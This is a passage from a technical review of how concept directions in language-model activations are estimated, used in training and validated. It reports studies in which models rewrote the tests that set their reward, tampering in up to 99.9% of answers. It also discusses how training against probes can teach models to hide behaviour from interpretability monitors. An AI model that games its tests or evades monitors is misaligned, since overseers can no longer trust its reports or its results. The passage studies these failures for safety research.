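To suppress B, Samanta and colleagues left the activations alone and trained only the network's output for B. The AUROC of that output fell to 0.504, which is nearly chance, and the error for A didn't change. But the activations still contained B, and restoring the output's original offset, a single number, brought the AUROC back to 0.820.

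## Training against a wrong direction

Steering and erasure apply the same arithmetic to every activation, so an analyst can work out in advance what a wrong direction will do. A probe penalty specifies only a score to lower, and training moves towards the weight changes that lower it with the least damage to the rest of the training objective. If the direction contains a confound, changing the confound often does less damage than changing the concept.

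### The cheapest way to lower a score

Suppose a probe's direction is 26° from the target, and its error points along a single confound. An activation with an amount *c* of the concept and *f* of the confound gets the score

$$0.9\,c + 0.44\,f.$$

Steering against this direction until the score falls by 1 lowers *c* by 0.9 and *f* by 0.44. The concept accounts for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the fall in the score.

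Training has to pay for each change. The concept may be expensive because the behaviour earns reward. For example, if human raters like flattery, a model that flatters less loses reward, but the raters may hardly care about a confound such as answer length. Suppose the costs are quadratic and the concept costs ten times as much to change:

$$\text{cost} = 10\,(\Delta c)^2 + (\Delta f)^2.$$

The easiest way to lower the score by a given amount is to change each feature in proportion to its weight in the score divided by the difficulty of changing it. This ratio is 0.9/10 for the concept and 0.44 for the confound. To lower the score by 1, training lowers *c* by 0.33 and *f* by 1.60, so only about 30% of the fall now comes from the concept.

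If the concept costs κ times as much to change as the confound, and the angle between the estimate and the target is θ, the concept's share is

$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa\tan^2\theta}.$$

With κ = 10, the concept's share is 55% at an angle of 16° and 15% at 37°, the angle of the honesty vector confounded with length. Reducing κ raises this share, but strengthening the penalty doesn't, because it increases both changes in the same proportion. If the model has another way to earn the same reward, it loses little by giving up the behaviour, and even a mediocre direction can mostly affect the concept. At 26° and κ = 0.1, the concept's share is 98%.

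The formula assumes that the concept's direction does not change during training. Models can also learn to lower a probe's score while keeping the behaviour, so even a perfectly estimated direction does not guarantee that training will remove the behaviour.

### Training the probe and the model together

An older method, adversarial removal, keeps updating the probe as the model changes. A classifier learns the task, a probe learns to predict the unwanted concept, and the layers that feed both are trained to improve the classifier's predictions and worsen the probe's. Kumar and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that this method can still favor a representation that contains the concept, even though the probe can correct a wrong direction during training.

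Four new made-up biographies show how. As before, gender is on the horizontal axis and profession on the vertical one, but now profession is hard to tell for the female nurse at (0.5, 1) and the male surgeon at (−0.5, −1), and easy for the male nurse at (−0.5, 3) and the female surgeon at (0.5, −3). The trainable layer compresses each biography to one number. It could simply keep the vertical coordinate, which ignores gender, or it could project onto a line tilted 27° towards the women:

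| Biography | Vertical coordinate only | Tilted line |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 3 | 2.46 |
| Female nurse | 1 | 1.12 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1.12 |
| Female surgeon | −3 | −2.46 |

Both versions separate the professions perfectly, but training the task classifier favors the tilted one because its margin is larger, at 1.12 instead of 1. The tilted number depends on gender, but a gender probe with any threshold is exactly as accurate on it as on the untilted one, because the four biographies are in the same order in both columns.

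The first part of the theorem generalises this example. It assumes a frozen representation with separate coordinates for the concept and the task, a linear trainable layer, and the same kind of correlation among borderline examples as the earlier lemma about maximum-margin probes. Under these conditions, some layer that uses the concept gives the task a larger margin than the ideal layer, with the same probe accuracy. The second part adds assumptions about the borderline examples, including that the task and concept labels agree on those nearest the task boundary. The layer that uses the concept then also scores better on the combined objective, which includes the probe's loss, so training would favour it.

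The experiments don't rely on these assumptions. Kumar and colleagues measured a classifier's reliance on the concept with a spuriousness score:

$$\left|\,1-\frac{\text{accuracy on examples that break the correlation}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples}}\,\right|.$$

A classifier that ignores the concept scores about zero. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. On the two collections of tweets, it made no significant difference. On the synthetic sentences, ordinary training produced a score of zero, and adversarial removal raised it. When adversarial removal started from a MultiNLI classifier that didn't use negation words, the classifier's score was low for the first six rounds and then rose, whatever the correlation between the labels.

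The probe's accuracy didn't show the problem. On MultiNLI, it fell to roughly the correlation between the two labels and then stopped falling. If the labels agree on 80% of examples, a probe can reach 80% accuracy by predicting the task label, even after the concept has been completely removed. A developer would therefore hope to see 80% accuracy, but that result doesn't establish that the concept is gone.

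### Selecting answers with a probe

Probe penalties had an early success in an easier setting, where they were used to choose between finished answers. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a sycophancy probe inside a reward model, which is a separate network that rates a language model's answers. They trained the probe on about 400 examples from four sources. The first source was a set of survey questions in which agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic, and a probe trained on it alone penalised any agreement, even with true statements. To separate sycophancy from agreement, they added film-review questions in which agreeing with a user who was right counted as non-sycophantic.

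They then asked a language model for up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the comment with the highest reward. The user either liked the poem, disliked it or gave no opinion. They measured sycophancy as the difference between how often stating a like made the comment more positive and how often stating a dislike did. As the number of candidates grew, this gap widened under the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but narrowed when they subtracted the probe's score from the reward. For another reward model, the original reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further.

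The direction may still contain a confound. In the probe's poem examples, sycophantic comments were positive or negative to match the user, while non-sycophantic ones were neutral. A probe that measured strength of opinion would score bland comments as less sycophantic, and training towards them would also narrow the gap.

Selection treats an imperfect direction more kindly than a penalty on the activations does. The candidates already exist, so their natural variation determines which features change, rather than the cost of changing them. If activations are normally distributed with covariance Σ, selecting answers with a low score *w*·*h* shifts the average activation along

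$$-\Sigma w.$$

If the covariance among candidates resembles that in the contrast set, selecting candidates with an ideal linear probe shifts the activations along the difference in means, even when the probe's weights point in a different direction. This is the same conversion that turns a filter into a pattern. The shift still includes any confounds in the difference in means.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) went on to change the model's weights, so their results allow a comparison between selection and a true penalty. They trained ten toxicity probes for Gemma 3 1B, each on a different set of 500 examples. The average cosine between two probes was 0.25. By the square-root rule for independent estimates, each probe has a cosine of about 0.5 to the direction they share, or an angle of about 60°. Averaging all ten would reduce the angle to about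 29°.

In their first method, the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The probe chose the least and most toxic answers, and direct preference optimisation trained the model to make the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. The second method was ordinary supervised training on toxic comments with a penalty for activations that the probe classified as toxic. Gradients flowed through the probe, but its weights stayed fixed. The results were:

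| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC of the training probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 0.11 | | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, penalty from one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, penalty from ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.957 |

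Preference training reduced the share of toxic answers from 0.23 to 0.14 or 0.15. Training with the text classifier reduced it further, to 0.11, but Wehner and Fritz also used that classifier to measure toxicity, so they evaluated the model on the same measure it was trained on. The supervised penalty reduced the share only from 0.38 to 0.35, a difference of three answers, because each share comes from 100 prompts in a single training run. The standard error of each share is between three and five percentage points, so even the fall from 0.23 to 0.14 is uncertain.

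Strengthening the penalty didn't clearly help either. In a separate test with ten probes, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 left toxicity between 0.32 and 0.42 with no consistent trend, compared with 0.40 without the penalty. This matches the earlier example's prediction for a probe whose score comes mostly from features that are easy to change. At 60°, if the shared direction were ten times as hard to change as the other features, it would contribute only 3% of the fall in the probe's score. But with differences this small, noise could hide a real effect.

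The probes remained useful after training. With the supervised penalty from one probe, that probe had an AUROC of 0.942 and newly trained ones reached 0.973, so toxicity was still readable along slightly different directions. After preference training, retrained probes did much better when a probe had chosen the answers than when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training gives the model a reason to keep the features that the probe uses. A simpler explanation is that the probe labelled answers from the original model once and wasn't used again during training, so nothing directly rewarded a low score on the new activations. That wouldn't explain why retrained probes did worse with the text classifier, but this result could be noise in a single run.

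### A penalty on shortcuts in reinforcement learning

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested a penalty on a behaviour that training strongly rewarded. They trained models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that determined their reward. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test, whether or not the model had tampered with them. Without a penalty, by the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini tampered with the tests in 99.9% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 78.9%.

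The models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then mostly attempted honest solutions, and returned to tampering when those rarely worked. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never returned to tampering, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. The reward a model lost by giving up tampering therefore depended on how much it could get from honest work.

The penalty uses a direction for taking shortcuts, computed as a difference in means from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In each pair, one sentence is a plan to game a measure and the other is a plan to do the job properly. In the three example pairs printed in the paper, every shortcut sentence contains "so I can" and every honest one contains "so I should". If the other pairs follow this pattern, the direction partly measures the difference between those two phrases. Even so, it separated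 tampering from other answers well in Wu and Tang's checks.

They recomputed the direction from the same sentences after training, and its cosine with the original was at least 0.99, with or without permission to tamper. This is good evidence that training barely changed how the models represented the difference between the two sets of sentences. The comparison can't reveal an error in the original direction, because both versions would contain the same confounds and nearly the same sampling error.

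The training method, group relative policy optimisation, generates 16 answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. For each answer *i*, Wu and Tang project an activation onto the shortcut direction to get a score $s_i$, then compare it with the other answers to the same prompt:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\,0.1)}.$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's average and standard deviation. They try two ways of reducing the reward $r_i$ of an answer with a positive $z_i$:

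$$r_i' = r_i - \alpha z_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_i' = r_i\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z_i}}\right).$$

Answers with below-average scores keep their full reward, so the model gains nothing extra from a very low score. The main experiments use α = 2.

In their description of the method, Wu and Tang take the activation from the last token of the prompt. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so this activation can't depend on the answer that follows. All 16 answers to a prompt would have the same score, every $z_i$ would be zero and the penalty would never apply. Since the penalty had a large effect, they presumably used activations from the answers themselves, as another section of the paper describes. Anyone trying to reproduce the result would need to know which tokens they used.

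The main results for models trained with permission to tamper were:

| Method | Phi-4-mini: tampering | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama 3.2 3B: tampering | Llama 3.2 3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating answers | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
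| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplied penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

They measured problem-solving when the models had no permission to change the tests, so tampering could not inflate those figures. Models trained without that permission from the start solved 15.2% and 6.8% of problems, so the multiplied penalty recovered most of the lost coding ability. Phi-4-mini's scores on two general coding benchmarks rose from 57.3% to 65.2% and from 48.2% to 51.0%. The same penalty reduced tampering from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

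These figures are better evidence than a fall in the probe's score would be, because tampering is easy to identify from the answer itself. However, the size of the penalty may explain the difference between the two formulas. If a tampered answer earns the full 3.5 points and has a shortcut score one standard deviation above average, subtracting the penalty leaves 1.5 points, which is still more than the 0.5 for code that compiles but fails the tests. Multiplying gives −1.6 points, which is less than the failing code gets. With α = 1, multiplying leaves 0.9 points, and Wu and Tang found that Phi-4-mini then tampered in 84.0% of its answers.

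At α = 2, any above-average shortcut score turns a positive reward into a negative one, however small the difference. When all the answers to a prompt are honest, about half would normally score above average, and any correct answers among them would lose their whole reward. When all the answers tamper, about half would go unpenalized. Penalizing honest answers did little harm in practice, since Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems when trained with the penalty but without permission to tamper. Failing to penalize some tampering may be one reason tampering never fell close to zero.

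The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, reduced tampering nearly as much without access to activations. It assessed only whether an answer appeared to exploit the test. A concept direction therefore has limited room to improve on a judge when the behaviour is visible in the text. Its advantage would have to come from behaviours that a judge can't detect from the text, which are also harder to measure after training.

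### Adding or removing a direction during training

Two other methods use a concept direction during training without rewarding a low score. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are differences in means for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. A developer who has to train on data that express a trait can add the trait's vector to the activations during training and stop adding it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait so that the weights don't need to learn it.

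Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B with data in which an assistant gives malicious advice. (Grant and one other team member work at Goodfire, a company that develops training methods of this kind.) A language model rated the trained model's malice from 0 to 100. Adding the vector at one layer reduced the rating from 91.7 to 33.3 on strongly malicious data and from 34.3 to 1.3 on milder data.

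Protection clearly depended on the vector's direction. On the strongly malicious data, a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and the sycophancy vector left 95%. A partly wrong estimate should still protect the model through its correct component, but less than an accurate vector of the same length would. A developer might compensate by increasing the strength, as with an ordinary steering vector. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, stronger vectors did protect more, but they also blocked harmless learning. When all the malicious examples were in capital letters, the undefended model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while a model trained with the vector at normal strength wrote 50.8%. Higher strengths prevented nearly all of the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

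Training on malicious data produced gradients that pushed activations further along the malice direction, but adding the malice vector during training reversed that push. Random vectors also caused a push back along their own direction. This suggests that a vector that mixes malice with a confound would train the model away from both, and that the effect on the confound would remain in the weights after the developer stops adding the vector. When the researchers forced the sign of the gradient along the malice direction, the amount of malice that the model learned changed as expected. Removing that part of the gradient weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the push back is one cause among several.

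The side effects can be larger than the intended effect. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, added a hallucination vector while training three models on data full of hallucinations. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from a standard benchmark, HarmBench:

| Model | Compliance, no vector | Compliance, strongest vector | Hallucination score, strongest vector |
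|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without the vector, the hallucination scores were above 96%. The vector therefore affected refusal much more than hallucination. The contrast set may have been confounded. A model that hallucinates attempts a question it can't answer, while a model that doesn't may decline, so the vector could contain a general willingness to comply. Training on the hallucination data had also weakened refusal, and the vector may have counteracted that damage. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the same pattern appeared in all three models.

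This side effect looks beneficial, but the results were less favourable on another benchmark, where compliance with unsafe prompts levelled off at 25% to 30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37% to 43% in the larger one. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, it raised compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the changes in refusal.

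Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes directions instead of adding a vector. It projects unwanted concept directions out of the activations during training, so that the model has to learn the task without them, and restores them afterwards. It can be used to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares it with stopping training early. In the models that became misaligned, an average of 93% of the task learning came before the misalignment, so stopping early sacrificed little. The study still describes concept ablation as having a better trade-off, although it requires interpretability work for each model.

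As with ordinary erasure, a wrong direction leaves part of the concept in the activations, and training can still use that part. Removing a direction taken from a different model can also increase the behavior it was meant to reduce. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports this for a model trained on medical advice. After training, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code increased it, although both had the same base model. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between misalignment directions from different datasets. Developers may therefore need to check a direction that works for one training set before using it on another.

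### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some AI safety researchers oppose any use of interpretability tools in training, which they call "the most forbidden technique". They mainly argue that developers need an independent check on a trained model, and that a lie detector can't provide one if the model has already been trained to satisfy it. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post from February 2026, applies this argument to Goodfire and warns that optimisation pressure eventually degrades the tool. It also acknowledges that the company's approach differs from a simple penalty on bad thoughts, and leaves open whether the difference matters.

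Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that a naive penalty makes a probe ineffective. It also warns that removing a concept's direction from the gradient will eventually fail if the model needs the concept to fit the training data. Goodfire therefore tries to avoid working against what the model learns from the data. In one project, it used a hallucination probe to provide the reward but ran the probe on activations from a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe still detected them in the trained model. As a safeguard, the company proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, so independent replications would be valuable.

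Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on such methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, but does not claim that developers should already use them on their most advanced models. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no inherent reason for proxies based on activations to be worse. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be the independent check that critics want to protect.

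Nanda thinks an intervention such as a penalty has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way for the model to do well at the task. If the model has an acceptable alternative, the intervention only needs to be harder to break than the alternative is to adopt. In the cost example, this is the difference between a high and a low κ. By this standard, preventing a model from generalising a narrow fault is a promising use, because the model can learn the task without becoming broadly misaligned. Penalising a behaviour that the reward strongly favours is much harder.

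Critics replied that keeping an independent detector matters most. If a penalty removes the signs of bad behaviour from the activations, the behaviour may continue undetected. One critic also expected developers to adopt any method that improves their models unless someone has already shown that it damages monitoring, which wrongly leaves others to prove the harm. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, so training might break a linear probe for one concept and leave other methods, or probes for other concepts, intact.

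People also disagree about whether to update the direction during training. Nanda worries more about regularly retrained probes than fixed ones, because retraining pushes the model to become hard to probe at all. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably fit a new one. A commenter objected that if a new linear probe still works after the model's representation has changed, further updates may well work too.

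The little evidence available favours fixed directions over ones updated during training. Probes retrained after Wehner and Fritz's fixed penalty worked well, while the adversarial method of Kumar and colleagues, which updates its probe throughout, often failed to remove the concept. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, encouraged image classifiers to use a concept by adding a training term that rewarded activations for lying along concept vectors computed from synthetic images. With simple shapes, computing the vectors once worked better than recomputing them, which made training unstable. On eye scans, the term raised average accuracy on five unfamiliar datasets only from 57.2% to 58.3%, but it helped much more when the researchers reversed an artificial marker that had matched the diagnosis during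 training. This larger benefit appeared only with settings taken from the simple-shape experiments. Settings chosen on validation scans with the same marker gave little improvement, because using the marker raised accuracy on those scans.

These studies used small models or image classifiers, and none isolates the effect of updating the direction in a large language model. A fixed direction also keeps whatever errors it had at the start. Goodfire's proposal to test with different tools would not expose those errors if both tools came from the same contrast set. In the honesty example, a second probe fitted to the same confounded answers would also partly measure length, so its honesty score could rise even if the model had only learned to write shorter answers.

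## Tests a direction should pass before use

Each kind of error in a concept direction needs its own test, because a stable direction can still be confounded, and one without confounds may still not control the model. The usual first check, accuracy on held-out examples, catches only the crudest failures.

### Held-out accuracy and control directions

Wu and Tang tested their shortcut direction on 20 sentence pairs not used to fit it. In all 20, the shortcut sentence scored higher than the honest one. A direction with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy is 86%. Raising that bound to 99% would take about 300 pairs, all of them correct.

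More pairs would not expose a confound, though. If the held-out pairs share the "so I can" and "so I should" wording noted earlier, a direction that detects only those phrases would also classify all 20 correctly. The test also didn't separate useful directions from less useful ones. Wu and Tang's directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated got 20 out of 20, but their scores followed the models' tampering much less closely.

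Control directions give stronger evidence. Wu and Tang also scored the models' answers along directions for verbosity, formality and code style. Tampered and honest answers might differ in any of these ways, so a direction that measured only style could have seemed to detect tampering. The control directions separated tampered from honest answers with an AUROC of only 51% to 57%, compared with 97% for the shortcut direction.

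A control direction rules out only the confound it measures, and only if it measures that confound well. Wu and Tang don't describe how they built theirs. A more direct control for the wording problem would be a direction fitted to "can" and "should" in sentences unrelated to shortcuts.

### Tests for sampling error and memorisation

The split-half cosine reveals sampling error, and the formula given earlier converts the cosine into an angle to the target. The split-half test can't detect errors that both halves share. In the data of Scherbakov and colleagues, the number of stories a concept pair needed was almost unrelated to how much its vector changed with the prompt format. The rank correlation was at most 0.13 in absolute value, so passing one of these tests is almost no evidence of passing the other.

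Training a probe on shuffled labels, as in Frank's experiment, shows how well it can fit its training examples by chance. A control task is a harder version of this test. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from 45 options. For their control task, they assigned each word one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, but a probe can memorise the labels and reuse them in new sentences. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

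On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the activations, because it could have memorised most of the answers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

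For concept directions, the repeated units are more often prompt templates, speakers or topics than words. An analyst with 40 templates could give each one a random label and check whether a probe predicts those labels on new prompts from the same templates. If it does, its high accuracy on the real labels may also come from recognising templates.

A probe can be highly selective without detecting the intended property. For example, a probe that detects alarming words instead of harmful intent would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which is too strong a conclusion when there are such confounds. Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, which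 made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the study suggested otherwise. The activations still encode which word is present when the labels are random, so a method that is good at extracting information can also do well on the control task.

### Transfer to new formats, languages and sources

Testing a direction on examples from a new source can expose confounds specific to the original one. Scherbakov and colleagues fitted each vector without the stories in one language, in one genre or from one of the two models that wrote them. They classified the omitted stories with this vector, then compared it with a vector fitted only to the omitted stories. The ranges below cover the medians for three models:

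| Omitted group | AUROC on the omitted stories | Cosine between the two vectors | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 | 16–19° |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 | 23–24° |
| One of two writing models | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 | 29–30° |

Classification was almost perfect throughout, even though changing the writing model rotated the vector by about 30°. Transfer tests should therefore include the cosine as well as the AUROC, especially for steering, which adds the whole vector to the activation. Good transfer also doesn't rule out a confound that every group shares. Both writing models received the same instructions and the same two example stories, so any habit these encouraged could appear in all the data.

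The same study tested five prompt formats, such as presenting the story alone, as a user's message or as an assistant's answer. The average cosine between the resulting vectors was 0.972 to 0.983 for the most similar formats, depending on the model, but 0.897 to 0.923 for the least similar, an angle of 23° to 26°. Scherbakov and colleagues call the vectors almost identical, which fits the most similar formats. The angle between the least similar is small enough for classification but could matter for steering.

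The changes were also systematic, with ten directions accounting for 71% to 75% of the squared change between formats. Vectors for how a model presents an answer, such as its verbosity or whether it shows its reasoning, changed most, while vectors for comforting versus tormenting barely changed. An analyst should fit and test presentation vectors in the format where they will be used.

Real text is a more demanding test than new stories. Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages. For each end of each concept pair, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts in each collection, marked the words with the strongest scores and asked a language model whether those words expressed the concept. It confirmed 49% to 54% of the candidates. Every one of the 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example for every model, and 920 to 953 pairs had at least 64 confirmed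 examples in one collection.

These results show that the vectors detect more than features of synthetic stories. But the 128 texts are the top 0.1% of each collection, and about half of them failed the check, even though one matching phrase was enough to pass. A 50% pass rate may be good for a rare concept but poor for a common one such as formality, and the study doesn't give the rate for randomly chosen texts as a comparison. The test also doesn't measure how many examples of each concept the vectors missed.

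When a direction fails a transfer test, the activations may still contain a better one. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) fitted deception probes to role-playing scenarios and tested them on concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Restricting a probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations made it perform nearly as well on the new data as a probe trained on that data. But finding those components required labels from the new data, and the original probe's weights did not identify them.

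### Random directions and stronger controls for steering

A common control compares a steering vector with random directions of the same length to show whether any push of that size would have the same effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much this control can establish, using a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They scaled the directions so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. This is fairer than matching lengths, because a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others.

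A badly wrong vector could easily have a larger effect than random directions. The 320 random directions had 26.5% of the fitted vector's effect on average, and none matched it. But directions with a cosine of about 0.30 to the fitted vector had 73% of its effect.

Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter control that keeps the paired differences $d_i$ but flips the sign of each one at random before averaging. Flipping the signs is meant to remove the concept while keeping everything else about the data. However, about a quarter of the 320 resulting vectors had a cosine above 0.5 to the original. Four of them had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8. The spread of these cosines is approximately

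$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (u\cdot d_i)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}},$$

where *u* is the unit vector along the average difference. More pairs don't reduce *A*, because the length of a sign-flipped average and its component along *u* shrink at the same rate. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, *A* is about 1/√(1 + *r*), where *r* is the noise-to-signal ratio for matched pairs. For the matched stories, with an *r* of about 2.8, that gives 0.51. Cleaner pairs therefore make this control less useful, since sign-flipped vectors are more likely to point along the concept or directly away from it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting *A* and the cosines alongside the result.

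None of these controls would detect a vector that makes a model contradict the user whether or not the user is right. To test this, Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite the same 64 facts, both with a user who was wrong and with one who was right, and scored the answers in two ways. Steering helped in all four combinations of model and score when the user was wrong, but did harm in three of them when the user was right. This suggests that the vector produces general disagreement rather than a preference for the truth.

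The result also depended on the type of answer. DeepSeek failed the test under both automatic scores, but in its free-form answers, human raters found 17 percentage points more correct answers when the user was wrong and no loss when the user was right. Qwen passed under one of the automatic scores but showed no clear improvement in free-form answers. Developers should run the test on the kind of output they care about.

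A vector may also control a broader category than its name suggests. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose comparing each vector with one built the same way for a competing concept. They fitted vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A language model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks. To measure specificity, they took each framework's score under its own vector, subtracted its score under the competing vector, and averaged the two differences.

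The vectors for the two ethical frameworks moved both frameworks' scores in the same way, whereas asking for one framework in the prompt raised its score and lowered the other's, by a combined 0.75 to 1 point. In all three models tested, the vectors' specificity was reliably below 1/12, the smallest gain that Xu and Sun considered useful. The part that distinguished the vectors accounted for only 5% to 8% of their squared length, and the part they shared resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework. The main test used only eight situations, but the main configuration gave the same result on 24 more. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones did separate, so it is possible to pass the test.

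A failed steering test does not rule out a direction. In Gangloff's experiments on mathematical concepts, a judge noticed when steering removed a concept (a change of −0.18, compared with −0.11 for random directions) but not when steering added one. A vector that fails to add a concept may still detect it. For attention heads, Torop and colleagues' sign test can show that a vector failed only because it had the wrong sign.

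### An audit of 17 models

The measured effect of steering also depends on the strength, layer and score that the analyst chooses. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined these choices in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit of 17 open-weight models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each concept, such as Paris, they took the difference in mean activations between sentences about the concept and neutral sentences, then used it to steer the models on neutral prompts.

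They first added the raw difference with a fixed coefficient at a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the concept's first token. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect increased steadily with size. This doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer, because the same coefficient produced a different change relative to the activation in each model. The raw difference was 12% to 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relationship to model size.

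The audit then applied four controls:

1. Choose the layer, strength and other settings on some of the concepts, and measure the effect on the rest.
2. Scale every direction to length 1, and make the push a set fraction of the activation's typical length at that layer.
3. Require the Paris direction to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither.
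4. Compare the scores with those from shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report confidence intervals.

With these controls, steering worked at every model size, but its effect showed no significant trend with size. The effect, measured as a difference in log-probability, rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). Steering worked best at about 80% of depth in all five models. With a fixed strength and a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through each model, the share of concepts that passed would have been 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% in order of model size, which looks more like steering collapsing as models grow. With settings chosen on other concepts, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

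The corrected result leaves open whether size makes a difference, because five models are too few to settle it. Wu, Zhao and Chen acknowledge that their interval allows a moderate increase. That interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling concepts and leaves out the variation between models. The average effects for the five models were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. A straight line through them has almost the same slope, 0.30, but an ordinary confidence interval based on their scatter runs from about −3.7 to +4.3.

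They also conclude that correcting any one of the three choices (strength, score or layer) removes the apparent trend. Their breakdown supports this only for the score, because they used the corrected score throughout and never tested a corrected strength or layer with the original score. Even with the corrected score, the uncalibrated strength and fixed layer gave a slope of 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which only just includes zero.

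Steering also worked in all the larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. The rest of the audit tested other claims about how models represent information, with mixed results:

- Linear probes recovered the latitude and longitude of cities in all 17 models.
- Neurons that respond to numbers seemed only to rise or fall steadily with the number when the researchers selected them by linear correlation. With a selection method that allowed other shapes, every model also had neurons that responded most to a middle value.
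- Disabling neurons selective for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but the equivalent result for English was significant in only five. When the researchers selected neurons by how strongly they fired instead, both results were significant in seven of the nine models tested.

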